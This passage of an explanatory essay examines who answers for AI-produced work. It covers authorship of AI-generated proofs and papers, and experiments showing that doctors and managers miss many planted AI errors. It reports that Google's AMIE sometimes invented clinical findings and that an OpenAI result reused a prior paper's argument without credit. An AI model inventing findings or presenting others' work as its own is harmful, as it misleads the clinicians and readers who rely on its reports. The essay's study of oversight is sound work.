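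Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is, and Doctorow is describing a business incentive more than the documented policy of any hospital. Still, in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the business software company Basware describes much the same problem. She says employees who face a long queue of unexplained recommendations will "just click through" and take the blame for choices they could not realistically challenge.

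Economists have a way to describe the difference between having a right to decide and actually deciding. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. The second depends on who has the information. In a simple version of their model, a boss must choose a project, and some of the options would be disastrous. By investigating, the boss learns enough to choose alone with probability *E*, and then gets a benefit *B*. A subordinate becomes informed with probability *e*. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves the subordinate's recommendation, which suits the boss with probability *α*. Before the cost of investigating, the boss can expect

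*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The subordinate's recommendation determines the decision with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the subordinate has no right to decide. The boss gains *B*(1 − *αe*) from investigating, per unit of *E*.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, but their analysis can also apply when the subordinate is a language model. The product *αe* is then the chance that accepting the draft gives the right result. If that chance is 50%, a full investigation is worth half of *B*. If it is 98%, the investigation is worth a fiftieth of *B*, and a sensible reviewer with other work to do will mostly skip it. Real authority then passes to the model's output, even though the approval chart hasn't changed. Aghion and Tirole also show that overload and urgent deadlines push real authority down to subordinates, and reviewers of AI work tend to be overloaded and short of time.

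None of this is necessarily a mistake, since accepting the draft may give good results on average. But the wholesaler will ask about one of the 2% of cases that went wrong, and the person who signed the draft will know almost nothing about that case.

### Five conditions for answering

These arguments suggest what a person needs in order to answer for a piece of machine work:

- knowledge of the subject, and of how the system tends to fail, so that they can recognize a bad result
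- time to examine the work before it goes out
- evidence apart from the draft itself, such as the source data and a record of what the system did
- power to refuse the work, or stop the system, without being punished for it
- a forum that will ask them questions and can act on the answers

Knowledge and the power to refuse are Matthias's two parts of control, adapted to an office. A reviewer also needs time and evidence for their formal authority to be real. Someone who lacks any of these four can take the blame for a failure but can't properly answer for the decision. The fifth requirement, a forum, comes from Bovens. Without one, a person who meets the other four has control but isn't accountable.

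The conditions apply to each decision, so different people may meet them at different points in the same workflow. In Wilczek's view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, and an employee who reviews one exception answers only for the decision they can actually make. ITPro gives the example of an invoice agent that might settle small discrepancies within a tolerance set by the finance team and pass unusual cases to an employee with the supporting records. A change to a supplier's bank details might need a separate check outside the agent's control. If the agent settles a small discrepancy wrongly, the finance team should explain the tolerance, since the employee never saw the invoice.

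In the Medicare case, the people who decided what the agent could access on the internet come closest to meeting the conditions. If the reporting is right, NaviHealth's case managers lacked the power to refuse.

### Does the person have to understand every step?

The bioethicist David Resnik thinks people cannot ethically take responsibility for something they do not understand, according to Prothom Alo's *এআইয়ের সহায়তায় লেখা গবেষণাপত্রের মালিক কে*, a Bengali summary of a report in *Science*. He says scientists should not publish what an AI did if they don't understand it.

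Applied strictly, this requirement would disqualify most managers. A hospital director answers for operations they could not perform, and a finance director for pension estimates that only an actuary could reproduce. The hospital director has to explain why they hired the surgeon, what results they monitored and what they did when the infection rate rose, but not how a particular incision was made. In research, *Authorship without writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that under specific conditions, using a language model resembles senior authorship, even if the model drafts the whole paper. Many fields would have to accept such use as authorship under their existing criteria or rewrite the criteria.

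The comparison is imperfect because the director can ask the surgeon about the incision, but AI work has no human preparer to question, as Ng pointed out. The manager of AI work needs another way to confirm that the result is right.

A writer sometimes already knows enough about the subject to check what AI drafted. Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, told the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg that he had not written his autobiography himself because he had used AI. Bjerre (2026) replies in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* that an author is the person who can answer for a text, and that AI does harm when it erodes that ability. Thorborg is well placed to spot a false sentence about his own life, even if AI drafted it.

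In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had produced it with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* reports that Alpöge said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. Two organizations that work on Lean reviewed the code and were confident in the proof, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

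The Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to a newspaper report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the proof, but that the computer checks proofs more strictly than he does, so one that passes its check will very probably satisfy him.

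Conrad and Kontorovich want different things from an author. If a forum asks whether the theorem is true, Alpöge can answer without following every line of the proof, by pointing to a check that anyone with enough computing power can repeat. He may have to admit that he is still learning why it is true. For many purposes the check is enough, but he must still understand what the computer checked. James Maynard of Oxford, who was 98 or 99 percent certain of the proof, warned in the same newspaper report that people must make sure Lean is proving the intended statement.

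So a person can answer for work without understanding every step, as long as they have an independent test of the result and know what the test covers. Very little office work has a test as good as Lean. The consulting firm can check the sums in its forecast by computer, but no program can confirm that the northern site is the better choice.

### Who can defend or retract a machine's paper?

An author's name on a paper gives credit and shows readers whom to question. Mathematicians now disagree about what to do when credit and responsibility would go to different parties. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which has more than 4,400 signatories and is endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, reserves both for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship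 mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the results came about, because a model generated the arguments. Staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean, and the company takes responsibility for their correctness. In a message quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, one of the Leiden Declaration's authors called it "very clever and extremely political" to take all of the responsibility and none of the credit. The same post points out that the Association for Computing Machinery, a major computer science publisher, would reject the arrangement. The association requires every author to be an identifiable human who takes full responsibility for the content, and it does not currently allow collective authorship.

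When OpenAI published an earlier result, on a problem about distances between points, a blogger named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected to singling out the people at the end of the process, because he saw the achievement as the whole company's. When a company signs for a proof, a forum can hold the company accountable without working out who did what, but the forum may never find an individual who can discuss the proof.

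Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the argument behind one of OpenAI's ten results first appeared in a 2016 paper he had co-written, and that OpenAI had presented it as its own. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, OpenAI repeated that it took responsibility for correctness, said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians, and promised small updates. It also reworded its announcement, which had wrongly said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. The Leiden Declaration makes authors responsible for complete and accurate citations as well as correct proofs. A Lean proof doesn't help with citations, because a computer can confirm an argument without any record of who thought of it first.

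A company can apparently retract a machine's paper quickly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts on 372 open problems. It withdrew three of them within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problem in an internal audit and also revised 14 other papers.

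Defending one of OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts is harder. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician's account of a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

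OpenAI has promised to withdraw papers that it cannot fix. But if nobody at the company can explain a proof and no computer has checked it, outsiders have to find the errors before the company can fix or withdraw the paper. Mathematicians, who should be the forum the company answers to, end up doing the author's checking, which they didn't volunteer for and can't easily charge for.

Naming a model as an author does little to help a skeptical reader. Claude can generate a reply to an objection, perhaps a good one, but nobody can sanction it for being wrong, and a person would still have to withdraw the paper. According to Computational Complexity, most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which bars AI authors because they cannot take responsibility. Levy (2024) rejects this reasoning in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. Many human authors in large collaborations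 could not defend their colleagues' parts either, yet journals still list them.

A physics paper from February 2026 listed Kevin Weil, a product manager at OpenAI, as an author "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, according to Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett in the Morning Star. This gave readers a person to contact, but the four physicists who had used the model could probably explain the result better.

Pennock (2024) suggests treating scientific authorship as less about writing a paper than authorizing it as a fair account of the evidence. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) asks scientists to oversee the agents, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions from colleagues and the public. According to Prothom Alo, the bioethicist Brian Earp would require at least one human "certifying author" to verify and confirm the final result.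 Credit could then reflect who or what did the work, and readers would know whom to ask about it.

Earp's certifier would still need a way to check the work. For a result with a Lean proof, they could check that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, then search the literature for earlier work. For the rest of OpenAI's October release, they would have to read and understand the arguments themselves, some of which specialists have already been unable to follow.

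## How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Unlike the documented failures, experiments can show how often people catch a machine's errors, because the researchers plant the errors or already know the right answers. Many of these experiments study doctors, whose diagnoses are fairly easy to score.

Catching errors is different from improving the final result. Doctors who follow most of a system's bad advice can still make better diagnoses overall if the bad advice is rare and the good advice is useful. Reviewers can also catch many of a machine's errors and still make its results worse by changing answers that were right.

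### Radiologists and mammograms

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists also saw a rating for each mammogram that supposedly came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up these ratings. The first ten were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

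*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists at every level of experience were less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

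The higher figures come from cases where the suggestion was right and may have helped the radiologists. The experiment compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how they would have done with no advice. The supposed product was also wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez concludes that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but that the size of the effect in routine screening is unknown. The effect could be smaller there because real patients are at stake, or larger because radiologists who rarely see errors may be less alert to them.

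People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, which they believed came from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Errors of omission may be harder to catch, because the machine's output contains nothing false. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers found a median of 71% without the AI and only 39% with it. Checking every region that the AI marked would not have revealed these cancers. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

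### Doctors using language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to Sánchez, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other doctors. The course evidently didn't make the doctors immune to the model's errors, but it may have helped. The trial can't show whether it did, because it included no untrained doctors.

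*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulated study of 223 health professionals. It reports that correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect support pushed accuracy well below what the professionals achieved without help. The tenfold figure probably refers to the odds, since a probability can't rise tenfold unless it starts at 10% or less.

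A doctor who agrees with a machine's wrong answer may have followed it or may have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI assistant listened and showed the doctors possible diagnoses. In the others, it produced diagnoses but did not show them to the doctors.

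When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The difference of 17 percentage points is a better estimate of over-reliance than the 55.8% alone, because doctors often made the same mistakes without seeing the suggestion. The difference was not statistically significant in a study of this size.

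The same doctors got better results with the assistant. They could submit up to three diagnoses per patient, and the right one was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. So the assistant may have misled the doctors more often when it was wrong and still helped them overall. This comparison calls for some caution because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, which they could do in a real clinic, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

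A cardiology trial produced one of the more encouraging results. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google. Specialists in inherited heart disease then graded both assessments without knowing which was which. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% of assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of those made without it.

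AMIE sometimes invented findings. The cardiologists who used it reported a probable, clinically significant invented finding in 6.5% of cases and no invented findings in 91.6%. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that the imaging report did not mention, then withdrew it when the cardiologist asked about it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists who oversee the system catch most of the findings it invents.

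The trial can't establish what share of AMIE's fabrications the general cardiologists caught. The reports of fabrications came from the cardiologists using AMIE, so they leave out any the cardiologists failed to notice, and the total is unknown. The specialists' grades showed no significant difference in extraneous content between the assisted and unassisted assessments, which gives some indirect reassurance.

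Another of AMIE's mistakes shows that a reviewer may need the patient's chart as well as the AI's output. Two tests had given different values for how well a patient's heart was pumping, and AMIE concluded that one of them must contain errors. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests. AMIE did not have the dates. A reviewer with only AMIE's summary might well have accepted its explanation.

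Doctors may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with notes by doctors who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. The result doesn't show whether they noticed its errors, because a doctor could occasionally accept a wrong assessment without writing noticeably different notes.

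### Do explanations help?

An explanation might give the reviewer something to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice, mistakes included, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

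Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Showing only the diagnosis added 5 points and showing the list added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues infer that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors identify the model's errors and override them.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses give less support to this explanation. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning adopted its wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. When the diagnosis came with only a brief explanation, they adopted it 25.0% of the time if the explanation was correct and 30.6% if it was not. The step-by-step reasoning apparently did little to help radiologists reject a wrong diagnosis.

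Some of the gain probably came from the model itself, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether the model was correct. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases where the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats. That comparison is inconclusive because it also removed many of the cases where the format could have made the most difference.

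The list of five diagnoses had a much clearer effect, and it was harmful. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63.3% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time if it was not. This is surprising, since a list of alternatives seems likely to make doctors reconsider. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options create an illusion of completeness, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. A consulting report that ranks five warehouse sites might similarly keep a partner from thinking of another town.

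Liu and colleagues report that visual or written explanations of a machine's recommendations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. They also report that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. If so, giving reviewers a source they can open, such as the sales table behind a demand forecast, may help more than a written explanation of why the forecast is sound.

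### When managers think the AI is an employee

Most office work involves reviewing documents, and firms have begun to describe the AI systems that draft those documents as staff. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. In 31% of cases, the organization's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. In 23%, AI agents already appeared on an organization chart or a chart of who does what work.

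About a week later, the researchers invited the same people to an experiment. Of the 857 who completed it, 44 failed an attention check, which left 813. Each had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents with planted errors. The human resources managers got job descriptions and the finance managers got budget documents. The drafts were identical for everyone in the same field, but the managers read one of three accounts of where they came from:

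- the manager had used an AI tool to draft them
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them
- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager, had drafted them

The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors, with recall (*R*), the share of the planted errors that the manager found:

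*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A manager who flags every line finds all the errors but has terrible precision, so the score penalizes both carelessness and indiscriminate flagging.

Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work found about 41% of the planted errors, and the other two groups did about equally well. This may be the study's most useful result for anyone who relies on a manager's sign-off, because experienced people who knew their task was to review the documents still missed more than half of the errors. They would presumably have found more with more time.

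Wiles and colleagues then separated the managers by whether their own organization listed AI agents on a chart. The label made a substantial difference only among managers whose organization did.

| Outcome | Agents on chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | No agents on chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | 0.44 | −0.07 | 0.49 | +0.02 |
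| Planted errors found | 37% | −7 points | 42% | +2 points |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 50% | +22 points | 45% | −3 points |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points | 62% | about +1 point |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | 12% | +2 points |

The researchers and the press usually cite the fall of 0.07 from 0.44 as a 16% drop. Kelly Services' *Technology & innovation*, a digest that summarizes the team's article in Harvard Business Review, reports 18% fewer errors caught. The two percentages may measure different things, since the share of planted errors found fell by about 19% on the paper's rounded figures. According to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a version of the paper published in July 2026 with a new subtitle, *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, still gives 16%.

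HRD also reports that managers carefully checked only the work attributed to a human employee. The March draft doesn't support this for managers in general, because describing the author as human barely changed average accuracy.

Wiles told HRD that managers who think of the AI as an employee feel the work is "already not my job" and pass the checking on to someone else. The increase in requests for another review fits this account, but it can also be read as good judgment. When a further review was free, almost everyone asked for one. In the version the table reports, managers earned money for asking if they had found less than half of the errors, and lost money for asking if they had found more. In firms with AI agents on the chart, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's drafts had typically found less than a third, so they were usually right to ask. They were worse at finding errors than managers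 who reviewed the tool's drafts, but by the paper's own measure, their decisions about when to ask matched their performance better.

The result is provisional. If 23% of the 813 managers came from firms with AI on the chart, each group had only about 60 of them. The researchers randomly assigned the labels but couldn't randomly assign managers to firms. Firms with AI on the chart tend to be larger, and their managers use AI more. Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and AI use, and none produced the same pattern.

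Besides the job title, the descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a newer AI more closely, whatever its title. This difference can't easily explain why the effect appeared only in firms with AI on the organization chart, but it makes the size of the effect harder to interpret.

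It is also unclear whether the researchers planned to examine this subgroup before they saw the data. If a team looks at enough subgroups, one of them will probably show an effect by chance. The public registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, dates from January 2026, just before the experiment. It lists the three descriptions and the outcomes but doesn't mention organization charts. The full analysis plan may mention them, but it isn't public. Until someone repeats the experiment, the safest conclusion is that calling an AI system an employee might make review worse in some firms, and there is no sign that it makes review better.

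### Polished output

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* gives some evidence, from everyday use of Claude, on whether people check polished work less. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*, Anthropic analyzed nearly 10,000 anonymized conversations from January 2026. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced an artifact, a finished product such as a document, code or an interactive tool.

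Users put more effort into instructing Claude in these conversations. For instance, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 3.7 points less likely to check facts, 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

The data can't establish the cause of this finding, though reports of it often say that polish lowers people's guard. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* points out that tasks involving artifacts may depend less on factual precision. Users may also check the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. An analyst who checks the output against the sales database in another window would be counted as not checking.

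### Does accountability make reviewers more careful?

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, is the classic study of this question. Participants performed simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was usually right but sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong instruction. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions.

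In an earlier study of professional pilots, published in 1998, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that telling the pilots they would be accountable made no difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. Perhaps professional pilots already feel accountable, so being told so adds little. Or careful people may both check more and feel more responsible, in which case a firm can't make others as careful by requiring a signature.

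How people are held accountable seems to matter a great deal. In a 1999 review of the psychological research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they must justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached the decision and whose opinion they don't know. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they have already done if they learn about the audience only after committing themselves.

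If this applies to AI review, the partner at the consulting firm should tell the analyst before the review to expect questions about how the forecast was checked, and should not mention a preference for the northern site. Asking only after the client complains would more likely produce excuses.

In firms with AI on the organizational chart, managers who reviewed ALEX-3's work found fewer errors and took less of the responsibility. That is what one would expect if feeling accountable makes people careful. But Wiles and colleagues asked managers whom they held accountable without varying whether the managers would have to justify their reviews, so the experiment can't show that feeling less accountable caused them to find fewer errors.

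Reviewers may also have good reason to check less as the machine improves, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggested. In research summarized in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that reliable AI makes human overseers harder and more expensive to motivate. When failures are rare, a reviewer who never checks will almost always get the same outcome as a diligent one, so the employer can't easily tell whom to reward.

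*Delegation and Verification under AI* reaches a related conclusion from a mathematical model in which workers have no automation bias. They choose how much to delegate and verify by weighing their own costs and benefits, which differ from their employer's. Very small differences in how well they can verify lead to sharply different behavior. Some workers become more valuable to the organization, while others delegate too much and become less valuable, even though the AI makes each task more likely to succeed. Both arguments are theoretical, but they suggest that training people to recognize automation bias won't be enough if skipping the check is in their interest.

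### When the machine is better than the reviewer

If the machine is more accurate than the person reviewing its work, the person's changes may make the result worse. This gives critics of human review a stronger argument than reviewers' inattention does.

The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, when AI systems were much weaker, so the AI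 is presumably the better of the two more often now.

In a trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty doctors worked through difficult written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with only their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the model alone also did better than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice.

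It helps to write down where the losses come from. Suppose the machine is right with probability *p*. The reviewer accepts its right answers with probability *a* and rejects its wrong ones with probability *r*. After rejecting a wrong answer, the reviewer finds the right one with probability *c*. The final result is then right with probability

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*rc*,

and the review improves on the machine alone only if

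(1 − *p*)*rc* > *p*(1 − *a*).

The left side is what the reviewer gains by fixing errors, and the right side is what the reviewer loses by overruling correct answers. Catching errors affects only *r*, so a reviewer with a high *r* can still make the results worse by rejecting too many good answers or by replacing one wrong answer with another.

In the radiology experiment, the model's diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning were correct 80% of the time (*p*). The radiologists rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses (*r*) and accepted roughly 91% of its correct ones (*a*). Rejecting correct diagnoses lowered their accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Replacing every wrong diagnosis they rejected with the right one would have raised it by 14 points. But the model alone was more accurate than they were, so they can have found the right diagnosis for at most about half of the wrong ones they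 rejected.

A better machine leaves less room for the reviewer to help. If *p* is 0.98 and *r* is still 0.70, even a reviewer who corrects every rejected error raises accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, and that gain disappears if the reviewer overrules more than about one in 70 correct answers.

This is a serious argument against having people routinely second-guess a machine that has proved more accurate than they are. It is a weaker argument against review in general, because the formula treats every error as equally bad and assumes the reviewer must supply a replacement. A partner at the consulting firm can send a report back and ask where the demand figure came from. If the figure is right, the firm loses some time but its answer doesn't get worse. Some reviewers look only for the few errors that would do serious harm, and they can be worth having even if they slightly lower the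 average score.

People and machines also do well together on some tasks. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with AI prompts and 40.4% without them. This result doesn't show how those doctors would do if the prompts were later taken away.

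These results are consistent with the eye-tracking study, in which readers with AI overlooked cancers that the system had missed. If the AI misses few cancers and finds many that people would overlook, total detection rises even though people become worse at catching its misses. The results don't show that the human readers are necessary, however, because the comparison was with people working without AI. The cardiology trial has the same limitation, since it showed that AMIE helped general cardiologists but didn't test AMIE on its own.

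Sánchez suggests that the difference depends on how easily a person can check the output. A radiologist can check a mammography system's output by looking at the spot it marks, but checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that people defer more when an output is hard to verify.

Anyone who wants to remove the reviewer must also show that the machine is better in the place where people will use it. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge the model's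 overall performance. The model also missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and clinicians had no alert to review in those cases.

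## Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

Most of the doctors and managers in these experiments presumably learned their jobs before AI could do much of the work, and they still missed many of its errors. People who use AI while they train, or who stop practicing because it does the work for them, might miss more.

### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore gets the unusual cases, which tend to be the hardest, and loses the routine work that used to prepare the operator for them.

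Bainbridge argued that manual skills fade without use. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they find out whether they understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator who only watches gets neither the practice nor the feedback. The first operators of an automated plant may still cope well because they spent years running it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience. Bainbridge also thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators so rarely have to step in.

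The partner at the consulting firm can tell when a growth rate looks too high because they used to build forecasts. If the junior analysts only review a model's forecasts, the firm may see no drop in quality until the partner retires.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies this line of research to systems that write and draw. When people move from producing work to evaluating it, they know less about the situation and can become complacent. The paper cites a legal study in which exam answers written with AI were more likely to miss hidden issues.

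People can lose a skill, never acquire it, or keep it but stop using it. Those who have stopped using it need a reason to look more closely, and retraining would not help them.

### Doctors before and after an AI detector

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill when they rely on AI comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Four Polish centers introduced such a system in late 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 procedures after it.

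The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed and that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that difference can't explain the fall because it should have raised detection. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed. Sánchez rates the result as an early signal that does not show a lasting loss of skill.

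A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Share of colonoscopies with a find | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
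|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| While using AI | not compared | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues expected the doctors to learn from the AI and keep some of the improvement. The inexperienced doctors appeared to do so, but mainly because those with low detection rates did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. Once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each procedure, the difference between the first and last phases almost disappeared.

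The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish study. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. For the experienced doctors, the final result could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 23% to 31%, a range that includes a fall nearly as large as the Polish one.

The Polish doctors were also still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor who gets AI prompts on some days may look less carefully on other days without having lost any skill. The Polish result could therefore reflect a change in habits, which might be easier to reverse than lost skill.

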